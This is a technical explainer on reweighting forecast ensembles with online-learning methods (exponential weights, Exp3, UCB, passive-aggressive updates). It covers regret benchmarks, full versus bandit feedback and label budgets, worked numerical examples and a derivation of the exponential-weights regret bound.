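# Reweighting a forecast ensemble over time: Exp3, UCB and passive-aggressive updates, and their regret guarantees

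## What reweighting an ensemble means, and what regret measures

A forecast ensemble is a set of models, called members, that all predict the same quantity, such as tomorrow's noon temperature at one airport or a country's electricity use over the next half-hour. Their predictions are usually combined into one forecast by a weighted average. Reweighting means changing the weights as outcomes come in, so that members with smaller past errors count for more.

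The relative quality of ensemble members often changes over time, so fixed weights may not be good enough. A weather service may upgrade one of its models, or the model that was best in summer may fall behind in winter. *Ensemble Modeling for Time Series Forecasting* (Bertsimas and Boussioux, 2023) uses "model drift" for a loss of predictive power that comes from changes in the data. It divides model drift into data drift, a change in the inputs (such as a new season or a shift in consumer behavior), and concept drift, a change in the target itself (for instance, because of a new sensor). For setting weights, the effect on the errors matters more than the cause, so it is more useful to define drift broadly, as any change over time in the members' error distributions or ranking.

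One response to drift is to treat each ensemble member as an arm of a "multi-armed bandit", track its losses, and shift weight between members so that the ensemble never does much worse than its best member. Regret measures how much worse it does. Bertsimas and Boussioux name Exp3, upper confidence bound (UCB) and online passive-aggressive algorithms as ways of adjusting the weights.

Combining forecasts is older than this theory. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace it back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton visited an ox-weighing competition and noticed that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the ox's weight. The modern literature begins with Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, although Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, also credits papers by Reid from 1968 and 1969. Bates and Granger took two sets of forecasts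 of airline passenger numbers, used each set's past errors to choose the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. They argued against keeping only the better forecast because, in their view, the other nearly always contains some useful independent information.

The word "arm" comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a player who faces a row of these machines and must decide which to play with each coin. The player sees only what the chosen machine pays. A player who stays with the machine that has paid best so far may never find a better one, but trying the others costs coins. In a forecast ensemble, each model corresponds to a machine, and deciding which model to rely on today corresponds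 to deciding where to put the next coin.

Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and in 1952 Robbins formulated the version in which each arm's rewards come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. Hannan's 1957 paper on repeated games started a second line of work, which led to a harsher version. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare it to a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's pay-off in every round, possibly out of malice. Computer scientists meanwhile developed "prediction with expert advice", in which the members are called "experts" and the forecaster learns how all of them did. *SafePredict* (2017) credits the field's best-known method, exponential weighting, to Littlestone and Warmuth and to Vovk. The field is also called "individual-sequence prediction" and "on-line learning", according to the online notebook *Low-Regret Learning* (2012).

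### One round

Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I*, combine temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations. They follow a protocol from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, and nearly every method in the field fits it. With K members, round t goes like this:

1. Each member i issues a forecast $x_{i,t}$.
2. The forecaster (the person or program that combines the members) picks one member's forecast or mixes several. The current forecasts and the whole past are available at this point, but the outcome is not.
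3. The outcome $y_t$ arrives.
4. A loss function scores the forecasts. Member i incurs the loss $\ell_{i,t}$ and the forecaster incurs $\hat\ell_t$.
5. The forecaster moves weight towards the members that did well and away from those that did badly, and round t+1 begins.

A loss is a score for which lower is better, typically the squared or absolute error. The theory requires losses to have a known upper bound, and they are usually divided by it so that every loss lies between 0 and 1. T is the number of rounds. Pfitzner and colleagues run the procedure separately for each pair of station and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), so in their work a round is one forecast in that pair's series.

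In the second step, picking a member and mixing the members' forecasts can give different losses, even with the same weights. A forecaster who picks member i with probability $w_i$ has an expected loss of $\sum_i w_i \ell_{i,t}$, the weighted average of the members' losses. A forecaster who mixes issues the single forecast $\sum_i w_i x_{i,t}$ and is scored on that. For squared error, absolute error and any other loss that is convex in the forecast, the mixture's loss is never larger than the weighted average of the losses, and it may be much smaller. So mixing is the better choice where it is possible. When the outcomes are discrete categories, however, an average of two forecasts may not be a valid forecast, as *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* points out, and the weights then have to serve as probabilities.

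Most methods keep the weights non-negative and make them sum to 1, so the mixture is a convex combination and always lies between the lowest and highest members. This makes the mixture easy to interpret, but no choice of weights can match an observation outside the members' range. Pfitzner and colleagues show a ten-day stretch in December at Chamonix, in the French Alps, when all but two of their members were too warm. The two that stayed near the observed temperature were the 10% and 30% quantiles of an ensemble forecast, which are poor members on average. The researchers kept them, along with the high quantiles, so that the observation would almost always fall inside the range.

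### Regret

Suppose three members forecast for six days, with these losses:

| Member | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

A is excellent for three days and then poor, B does roughly the reverse, and C is mediocre throughout. A forecaster who picks one of the three uniformly at random each day has an expected total loss of 2.5.

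On its own that 2.5 tells us little, because we don't know how hard the six days were. Nor can anyone promise a low total in advance. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* gives the reason: whatever the learning procedure, some sequences of outcomes will make its total loss grow in proportion to T. A forecaster who has only bad members to work with may well do badly. The more modest aim is to do nearly as well as the best member, and regret is the shortfall:

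$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t\;-\;\min_{i=1,\dots,K}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t}$$

The first term is the forecaster's total loss. The second is the total loss of the single member that did best over all T rounds. In the example, that member is B, with a total loss of 2.3, so the random picker's expected regret is 0.2.

Because regret is a difference, a loss added equally to every total cancels out. If all the losses on days 4 to 6 were 0.1 higher, each total would rise by 0.3, including the random picker's, and the regret would still be 0.2. This is an advantage of the measure, but it also means that an ensemble whose members all lose 0.9 every day can have zero regret and be useless. The formula also assumes that the members' losses would have been the same whatever the forecaster did. That is safe for temperature, but may not be for a published price forecast that traders act on. Bubeck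 and Cesa-Bianchi call the interpretation of regret ambiguous when pay-offs depend on the player's earlier choices.

The standard requirement is that regret grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, shrinks towards zero or falls below it. *SafePredict* calls algorithms that guarantee this "Hannan consistent". With losses between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so a guarantee of "at most T" is empty. A guarantee of "at most 0.05T" is stronger, but it still allows the forecaster to trail the best member by an average of 0.05 per round, however long it runs. If regret instead grows like $\sqrt{T}$, for example, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

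The random picker fails this test, even though its expected regret over the six days was only 0.2. If those six days keep repeating, each repetition adds 2.5 to the picker's expected loss and 2.3 to B's. The expected regret therefore grows by 0.2 every six days, and the average stays at one-thirtieth per day however long the sequence runs.

Regret can also be negative. The benchmark is a single member, chosen in hindsight and used throughout, so a forecaster who mixes members or switches between them well can beat it.

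### The average over many runs and the regret of one

The expected regret of 0.2 is an average over the picker's random choices, but a single run uses only one set of those choices. There are 729 ways to pick among three members on six days. Their totals range from 0.9 to 4.2, and their regrets from −1.4 to 1.9. The standard deviation is about 0.58, nearly three times the expected regret. A bound on expected regret therefore doesn't rule out a bad run, and a forecaster who runs the system once should look for a bound that holds with high probability. A forecaster who mixes the members by a fixed rule doesn't have this problem, because the rule involves no random choices.

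A further distinction matters when the losses themselves are random. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi separate the expected regret, in which the benchmark is the member that turned out best in each realisation, from the *pseudo-regret*, in which the benchmark is the member with the lowest expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\hat\ell_t-\min_i\sum_t\ell_{i,t}\Big],\qquad \bar R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\hat\ell_t\Big]-\min_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\ell_{i,t}\Big]$$

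Pseudo-regret is never the larger of the two, and coin tossing shows how they come apart. Say that two members each lose 0 or 1 according to their own fair coin. Neither is any better than the other, every way of picking between them expects to lose 50 in 100 rounds, and the pseudo-regret is zero. But after 100 rounds one member will usually have been luckier, and on average the luckier one has lost about 2.8 less than 50. The expected regret is therefore about 2.8 for everybody, and it grows like $\sqrt{T}$. No skill could have avoided it. This is why pseudo-regret bounds for well-behaved random losses can look far better than expected-regret bounds for the same problem, and why it is a mistake to compare the two directly. (In the six-day example the losses are fixed numbers, and the two notions coincide.)

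### What to measure against

The best single member is the standard benchmark, but it is not very demanding. If one model is always 1 degree too warm and another is always 1 degree too cold, each has a squared-error loss of 1 in every round, while their equal-weight average has zero loss. A forecaster who uses the warm model for T rounds has zero regret against the best single member, but a total loss of T that the average would have avoided.

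For squared error an identity that Pfitzner and colleagues quote shows where the gain comes from. With $\hat y_t$ for the mixture's forecast,

$$(\hat y_t-y_t)^2=\sum_i w_i\,(x_{i,t}-y_t)^2-\sum_i w_i\,(x_{i,t}-\hat y_t)^2 .$$

The mixture's error is the members' average error minus their spread around the mixture, which for the warm and cold models is 1 − 1 = 0. But Wang and colleagues note that members' errors rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth like this in practice, because members tend to learn from overlapping data by similar methods.

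This suggests a second benchmark, the best fixed convex combination, which is the single set of weights that would have given the lowest total loss if used in every round. It is at least as hard to match as the best single member, because putting all the weight on one member is an allowed combination. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) measure regret against it for this reason in *AdaWeather*, which combines probabilistic temperature forecasts over India. In the French temperature data of Pfitzner and colleagues, the best single member in hindsight has a root mean squared error of 1.37 °C and the best fixed combination 1.23 °C. A forecaster who exactly matched the best member there would still have a mean squared error roughly 0.36 squared degrees higher than that of the best combination.

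The table of six days doesn't determine this benchmark, because it records losses but not the direction of the errors. Suppose the losses are absolute errors. On day 4, A lost 0.8 and B lost 0.2. If A was too high and B too low, a mixture with one-fifth on A and four-fifths on B has no error. If both were too high, every mixture of the two loses at least 0.2. If, on each day, all three members err in the same direction, a mixture's loss is exactly the weighted average of theirs, so the best fixed combination is B alone, with a total loss of 2.3.

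What the table does show is that the best member changed. Following A for three days and B for the next three would have cost 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The third benchmark is built on this: the best sequence of members with at most S changes. The forecaster's total loss minus that of the best such sequence is the tracking regret,

$$R_T^{(S)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t\;-\;\min_{\substack{i_1,\dots,i_T\\ \text{at most }S\text{ changes}}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i_t,t}.$$

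With S = 1 the random picker's expected tracking regret is 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, eight times the ordinary regret. Even a forecaster who followed B from the start, with no regret at all in the ordinary sense, has a tracking regret of 1.4. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) draws the conclusion that ordinary regret is meaningful only in stationary environments, where one member does well throughout. That goes a little far, since low regret still protects the forecaster from doing much worse than B. But 1.4 is a lot to lose in six days. (That paper lets S count the stretches between changes, so its S = 1 is the case of no change at all, here S = 0. Anyone comparing bounds across papers should check which convention is in use.)

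Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, computed all three benchmarks on Slovak and French electricity demand. The Slovak data cover one hour of the day over 1,095 days, with 35 ensemble members, and the French data cover 15,360 half-hours, with 24 members. The benchmark figures are root mean squared errors.

| Benchmark, chosen in hindsight | Slovak demand (MW) | French demand (GW) |
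|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed convex combination | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Best sequence, at most 50 changes | 23.1 | 0.534 |
| Best sequence, no limit on changes | 9.4 | 0.223 |

The single-member row needs caution because members in these data sometimes abstain. Each member is scored only on the rounds in which it gave a forecast, while a sequence has to forecast every round. Some good Slovak members abstained on the difficult days, which improves their scores so much that the best single member beats the best sequence with at most 10 changes (32.1). In France the members were more active when forecasting was hard, so the best single member looks worse than it should, worse even than a plain average of the active members (0.724). The drop from the second row to the third is large and easier to trust. Fifty changes in the French data is about one every six days.

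*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) calls the standard in the last row, having the best member in place at every step, almost impossible to meet because it amounts to knowing that member in advance. In the example of the two coin-tossing members, the best sequence with unlimited changes loses only when both coins come up badly, in a quarter of the rounds, while every real forecaster expects to lose in half of them. The expected tracking regret is therefore T/4, which grows in proportion to T even though there is no pattern to track. Guarantees for a changing best member therefore apply only when S is small compared with T.

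## Which errors the forecaster gets to see

To shift weight towards the better members, a forecaster has to know how well each of them did. This is usually possible, because once the noon temperature is in, anyone can compute the error of every model that issued a forecast, whether or not the published forecast used it. This is called full information. Under bandit feedback, the forecaster learns only the loss of the one member chosen, just as a slot-machine player sees only the payout of the machine played. Most forecast ensembles have full information, so they are not bandit problems, even when people call their members arms.

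In the six-day example, member A's loss jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 on day 4. A forecaster with full information also sees that B lost only 0.2 that day and that C lost its usual 0.4, so the day was not especially hard and the problem is with A. A bandit forecaster that has followed A from the start sees only A's losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and can't tell whether the problem is with A or the day was hard for every member. To find out, it has to pick B or C on a later day and accept that member's loss.

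### When feedback really is partial

Feedback is usually partial because ensemble members take money or computing time to run. An agency may have enough computing time for only one or two runs of a large simulation per day, and a company that pays for each call to a language model may not want to send every question to six models. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2026), in *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing*, study a search system that sends each query to one of several models that match queries to items. Calling every model would be too expensive, so the system receives recommendations only from the one it chose.

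The forecaster can score any member whose forecast exists when the outcome arrives, even if that forecast wasn't used. A forecaster who publishes one model's forecast each day but runs all ten therefore has full information. A skipped member can sometimes be run later on stored inputs and scored then, provided it uses nothing that became known after its forecast was due.

The other reason is that measuring the outcome may be expensive. Ten models can predict a field's crop yield at almost no cost, but checking their predictions requires a survey. In machine learning, the true outcome is called a label. In *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, Audibert and Bubeck (2010) use "label efficient" for the game in which the forecaster may ask for at most m labels in T rounds. The forecaster can score every member in the rounds when it gets a label, and none in the others.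 They also consider a harder game, in which the forecaster may still ask at most m times but sees only the chosen member's result.

A label doesn't help rank the members if they all issue the same forecast, because they all have the same loss. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) presents a method for deciding in each round whether to collect the label when outcomes are yes-or-no. In a simulation with 225 members and 50,000 rounds, the method's regret was only slightly higher than that of a forecaster who collected every label, and the number of labels it used grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

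### What partial feedback costs

For losses between 0 and 1, the standard upper bounds on expected regret are

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}\;\;\text{(exponential weights, full information)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{2\,TK\ln K}\;\;\text{(Exp3, bandit feedback)}.$$

With K = 10 members and T = 1,000 rounds, these come to about 34 and 215. Their ratio is 2√K for any number of rounds, or about 6.3 here. The bandit forecaster needs 4K times as many rounds to reach the same average regret per round, so 40,000 instead of 1,000. For a daily forecast, that is about 110 years instead of just under three.

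A bound of 215 is also weak in absolute terms, because it allows the forecaster to trail the best member by an average of 0.215 per round. If the best and worst of the ten members differ by less than that, a forecaster who picked the worst one every round would still satisfy the bound. The full-information bound rules this out once the gap exceeds 0.034.

Part of the ratio comes from how the bounds are proved. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a factor of √K for bandit feedback because it compares two bounds proved in the same way. The extra factor of 2 appears when the bandit bound is compared with the sharpest full-information bound. Exp3 is also not quite the best possible bandit method. Audibert and Bubeck show that the lowest achievable worst-case pseudo-regret grows like $\sqrt{TK}$ under bandit feedback, without the logarithm, and like $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ under full information.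 A better algorithm than Exp3 can therefore narrow the gap between the two settings but cannot close it.

Scarce labels have a similar effect. With labels for only m rounds, the bound Audibert and Bubeck give is of order $T\sqrt{\ln K/m}$ if each label scores every member, and $T\sqrt{K/m}$ if it scores only the chosen one. Apart from logarithms, all four cases fit a single formula. If N is the number of individual losses seen over the whole run, the regret bound is of order

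$$T\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{N}}.$$

The number of errors the forecaster sees, N, is KT under full information and T under bandit feedback, where K is the number of members and T is the number of rounds. If the forecaster scores members in only m rounds, N is Km when it scores all of them and m when it scores only the chosen one. Scoring all ten members on 100 days gives a bound of the same order as scoring one member on each of 1,000 days, because N is 1,000 in both cases.

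If each observation has a price c, in the same units as the loss, the forecaster can decide how many to buy. Scoring all K members in n of the T rounds costs cKn and leaves a regret of order $T\sqrt{\ln K/n}$. The sum of the two is smallest when n grows like $T^{2/3}$, so a run ten times as long needs only about 4.6 times as many scored rounds. The total is then of order $(cK\ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) proves a bound with this main term and shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on it in the worst case.

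### Consulting a few members each round

Many forecasters can afford more than one member per round but not all of them. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, give an algorithm for consulting M of the K members:

1. Draw one member at random according to the current weights $w_i$ and issue its forecast.
2. Draw M − 1 of the other members, all with equal probability, and obtain their forecasts too.
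3. When the outcome arrives, score the M members consulted. Divide each loss by the probability that its member was consulted, which is
$$p_i = w_i+(1-w_i)\,\frac{M-1}{K-1}.$$
Record a zero for every other member.
4. Add these figures to the running totals and compute exponential weights from the totals.

The division in step 3 is called importance weighting, and it makes the estimates right on average. Suppose K = 10 and M = 3, and a member with a weight of 0.01 would lose 0.3 in this round. The forecaster consults it with probability 0.23 and then records a loss of 0.3/0.23 ≈ 1.30. It records zero in the other 77% of cases, so the average recorded loss is 0.3.

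Seldin and colleagues prove a regret bound of $2\sqrt{(K/M)\,T\ln K}$ for a learning rate that doesn't depend on T. If T is known in advance, the same proof with a fixed learning rate gives $\sqrt{2(K/M)\,T\ln K}$. For K = 10 and T = 1,000, this works out as follows:

| Members consulted per round (M) | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 215 |
| 2 | 152 |
| 3 | 124 |
| 5 | 96 |
| 10 | 68 |

The first row is the Exp3 bound. The last row is twice the usual 34 because the proof is designed for estimated losses and is not the sharpest available when no losses need estimating. Consulting a second member lowers the bound the most, by 63, and consulting a third lowers it by a further 28.

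Consulting a second member also makes the result of a single run more predictable. With M = 1, if a member's weight has fallen to 0.001, the forecaster multiplies that member's loss by 1,000 in the rare rounds when the forecaster picks it. With M = 2 and K = 10, the forecaster consults every member with probability at least 1/9, so it never multiplies a loss by more than 9. Seldin and colleagues point out that this makes it easy to prove bounds that hold with high probability, not only on average.

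The algorithm issues one member's forecast and uses the others only to learn. A forecaster who has obtained three forecasts may prefer to average them, which may well be better for squared error, but this proof doesn't cover averaging.

### Language models with a limited scoring budget

In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) examine a case in which running a member and scoring it are both expensive. Their system sends each prompt to only one of K language models, because text answers can't be averaged like temperatures. A human or a stronger model can judge the quality of the answer, but the budget allows this in only m of the T rounds.

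Regret is measured against the best model for each prompt, a more demanding benchmark than the best single member. Each prompt has d numerical features, and a model's expected score is assumed to be a linear function of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bounds are $dT/\sqrt{m}$ when feedback scores all K models and $dT\sqrt{K/m}$ when it scores only the model that answered.

The algorithms ask for feedback at roughly regular intervals, but not necessarily on the latest prompt. They look back over the earlier prompts and choose the one whose score would most reduce the uncertainty about the models. One of the tests used Nectar, a public collection of prompts with answers already judged by GPT-4, with six models, 40 features and 60,000 rounds. The regret, averaged over five runs, was:

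| Rounds with feedback (m) | All six models scored | Only the chosen model scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

The bounds suggest a ratio of √6, or about 2.4, between the columns, but the observed ratio is 5 in the first row and 21 in the last. The number of scores doesn't explain the difference either. Scoring all six models for 1,000 rounds gave 6,000 scores and a regret of 673, while 10,000 scores of chosen models gave a regret of 1,839. A likely reason is that the bandit version has to send real prompts to weaker models to learn about them, and each of those prompts adds to its regret. Full information avoids that loss but requires five extra answers every round.

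Looking back helped only under bandit feedback, where it reduced regret by 24% at m = 5,000 compared with scoring the current prompt. When all six models were scored, the two approaches were almost equal at that budget (214 and 219), and scoring the current prompt did slightly better at m = 1,000 and m = 2,000. Looking back also relies on old scores remaining informative, and a score from 10,000 rounds ago could mislead if users' behaviour has changed. Wei and colleagues tested on fixed datasets and acknowledge that these may not reflect such changes.

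### An "Exp3" that sees every error

The names of methods are not a reliable guide to the feedback they use. In the 2023 version of their paper, Bertsimas and Boussioux present Exp3, UCB and passive-aggressive updates as methods for the bandit setting. But the formula they give for "Exp3" is, in the notation used here,

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{\exp(-\eta L_{i,t})}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\eta L_{j,t})},\qquad L_{i,t}=\sum_{s=t-t_0}^{t}(y_s-x_{i,s})^2,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{t_0}}.$$

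(The printed version has the normalising sum inside the exponential, so its weights would not sum to 1. The form above is evidently the intended one.)

$L_{i,t}$ is member i's total squared error over a window of recent rounds, whose length is set by $t_0$. The formula uses every member's error in every round, so it is exponential weights with full information, restricted to a window. Exp3 instead draws one member at random and divides its loss by the probability of having drawn it. The learning rate is also the standard full-information choice, with the window length in place of T. *Online Learning* sets the rate for Exp3 at $\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, which is smaller by a factor of 2√K for the same number of rounds.

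Each passive-aggressive update uses all the members' forecasts and the outcome, so it is not a bandit method here either. UCB is a bandit method, but the 2023 version does not test it. The current version, which adds Henry Mao as an author alongside Bertsimas and Boussioux, accurately calls the windowed method "windowed EWA" (exponentially weighted averaging).

Results published for this "Exp3" are not evidence about the real Exp3 algorithm. Someone who took the name literally and ran the real algorithm on ten members would use only one of the ten errors available each day. Looking up the guarantee under that name would also give a bound of 215 instead of 34. Strictly speaking, neither bound applies, because both proofs use weights based on the whole past rather than on a window.

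### From feedback to method

The choice of method depends first on which errors the forecaster sees, then on what kind of weights are acceptable and how the losses behave.

| What the forecaster sees | Further condition | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's forecast, and the outcome, in every round | Weights must be non-negative and sum to 1 | Exponential weights |
| Every member's forecast, and the outcome, in every round | Weights may take any value | Passive-aggressive updates |
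| Every member's forecast, but the outcome in only some rounds | The forecaster can choose when to ask for the outcome | Exponential weights with label-efficient sampling |
| The losses of the chosen member and a few others | The forecaster can choose the others at random | The algorithm of Seldin and colleagues |
| Only the chosen member's loss | No assumption about how losses arise | Exp3 |
| Only the chosen member's loss | Each member's losses vary randomly around a stable average | UCB |

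## Reweighting when every member's error is seen: exponential weights

When every member's loss is recorded, a forecaster can use whichever member has the lowest total loss so far. This rule, called follow-the-leader, works well when one member takes the lead early and keeps it. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) prove in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that, for losses between 0 and 1, the rule's regret never exceeds the number of times the lead changes, counting round 1 as a change.

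The trouble starts when the lead changes often. In their worst case, two members forecast for 1,000 rounds with these losses:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Second member | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

No member leads in round 1, so the follower splits the weight. The second member then leads by 0.5, so the follower uses it in round 2 and loses 1. That puts the first member ahead by 0.5, so the follower switches to it in round 3 and loses 1 again. The follower loses about 999 in total while each member loses about 500, so the regret is about 500 and grows by half a point per round for as long as the pattern lasts.

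Follow-the-leader shows a milder form of the same fault in the six-day example with members A, B and C. It stays with A through A's bad days, 4 and 5, and ends with a total loss of 2.77, compared with 2.3 for B and an expected 2.5 for the random picker.

### The algorithm

Follow-the-leader moves all the weight even when the lead is tiny. Exponential weights, also called Hedge or EWA, makes the shift depend on the size of the lead. If $L_{i,t}$ is member i's total loss over rounds 1 to t, its weight in round t is

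$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\exp(-\eta L_{i,t-1})}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\eta L_{j,t-1})}.$$

Every member starts with weight 1/K. After each round the forecaster multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta\ell_{i,t})$ and rescales them to sum to 1. The learning rate η sets how much more weight a member gets for a given lead in cumulative loss. As η approaches zero the weights approach the plain average, and as it grows without limit the algorithm approaches follow-the-leader.

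The table below shows the six days with η = 1. The last column is the weighted average of the members' losses on the following day.

| Weights after day | A | B | C | Loss on the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
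| 6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 | |

The total is 2.64, so the regret is 0.34. This is lower than follow-the-leader's regret but higher than the random picker's, because most of the weight was on A when A failed. The guarantee for exponential weights covers the worst case and doesn't ensure that it beats equal weights in any particular week.

### Proof of the bound

The proof follows one number, the sum of the unscaled weights, $W_t=\sum_i\exp(-\eta L_{i,t})$. It starts at $W_0=K$ and shrinks as losses accumulate.

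It can't shrink too far, because the best member's term is part of the sum. If $L^*$ is the best member's total loss after T rounds, then $W_T\ge\exp(-\eta L^*)$, and so

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\ge\;-\eta L^*-\ln K.$$

But it must shrink whenever the forecaster loses. From one round to the next,

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_i w_{i,t}\,\exp(-\eta\ell_{i,t}),$$

which is the expected value of $e^{-\eta X}$ when X is the loss of a member drawn at random according to the weights. The mean of X is the forecaster's expected loss $\hat\ell_t$. Hoeffding's lemma gives, for any X between 0 and 1,

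$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,[e^{-\eta X}]\;\le\;-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

To see why, call the left-hand side ψ(η). Then ψ(0) = 0, the first derivative at zero is −E[X], and the second derivative at any point is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution. Since X lies in an interval of length 1, that variance is at most 1/4, so the second-order term of the Taylor expansion is at most η²/8.

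Adding this inequality over all T rounds gives $\ln(W_T/W_0)\le-\eta\sum_t\hat\ell_t+\eta^2T/8$. Putting the two limits together and dividing by η,

$$R_T=\sum_t\hat\ell_t-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the price of starting with equal weights, and it falls as η rises. The second is the price of reacting to noise, and it rises with η. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

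$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad R_T\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}.$$

This bound gives the figure of 34 for ten members and 1,000 rounds. The learning rate in that case is about 0.136, so a member's weight falls to half of another's when its total loss is 5.1 higher. De Rooij and colleagues note that the bound matches the known lower limit on worst-case regret.

For the six days, the best rate is 1.21 and the bound is 1.8, more than five times the actual regret at η = 1. The bound can be even looser on real data. If losses run up to M instead of 1, the bound is M times as large. Pfitzner and colleagues combined eleven temperature forecasts over about 1,250 days. If no error exceeded 10 °C, M would be 100 for squared error, and the bound on regret would be 3.1 squared degrees per day, which is more than the best member's mean squared error of about 1.9.

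### Averaging the forecasts instead of drawing one

The proof concerns the weighted average of the members' losses, which is what a random pick expects to lose. For a convex loss the averaged forecast never loses more than that, because a convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. With $\hat y_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}x_{i,t}$ and $\ell'$ for the slope of the loss in the forecast,

$$\ell(x_{i,t},y_t)\;\ge\;\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)+\ell'(\hat y_t,y_t)\,(x_{i,t}-\hat y_t).$$

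Multiplying by $w_{i,t}$ and summing over the members gives Jensen's inequality, $\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)\le\sum_i w_{i,t}\,\ell(x_{i,t},y_t)$. The last terms cancel because the members' weighted deviations from their weighted average sum to zero.

The regret bound therefore also applies to the averaged forecast. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) make this point in *From Many Models, One* for forecasters whose score depends on the combined forecast. The bound for the average holds in every run, so a forecaster with full information and a convex loss has no reason to sample a member instead.

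Averaging can hurt when the loss isn't convex. Suppose the loss is 1 when the forecast misses by more than 2 °C and 0 otherwise. If two members forecast 15 °C and 25 °C and the outcome is 15 °C, picking one at random with equal probability gives an expected loss of 1/2, while forecasting their average, 20 °C, gives a loss of 1.

### Why squared error allows constant regret

For squared error on a bounded range, averaging tightens the bound, so the regret against the best member can stay below a constant multiple of ln K however long the forecaster runs.

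The property behind this is exp-concavity. A loss is exp-concave at rate η if $\exp(-\eta\,\ell(x,y))$ is a concave function of the forecast x for every outcome y. For such a loss, Jensen's inequality applies to the exponential itself:

$$\exp(-\eta\,\ell(\hat y_t,y_t))\;\ge\;\sum_i w_{i,t}\exp(-\eta\,\ell_{i,t})=\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}.$$

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the rest of the proof, which is short. Taking logarithms and adding over the rounds shows that the forecaster's total loss is at most $-\frac1\eta\ln(W_T/W_0)$, which is at most $L^*+\ln K/\eta$ by the first half of the earlier proof. This proof doesn't need Hoeffding's lemma, so the term $\eta T/8$ disappears and there is no longer any reason to lower $\eta$ as $T$ grows.

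For squared error the largest permitted rate comes from the second derivative. With z for the error, $\exp(-\eta z^2)$ is concave as long as $\eta\le1/(2z^2)$. If forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, errors are at most 1, so η = 1/2 works and

$$R_T\le 2\ln K.$$

For ten members, this bound is 4.6 regardless of T, which is lower than the general bound from the nineteenth round on. If errors can reach B instead of 1, the learning rate becomes 1/(2B²) and the bound becomes 2B² ln K. In the French temperature example, with B = 10 °C, the bound is about 480 squared degrees over the whole period, or 0.38 per day, compared with 3.1 under the general bound.

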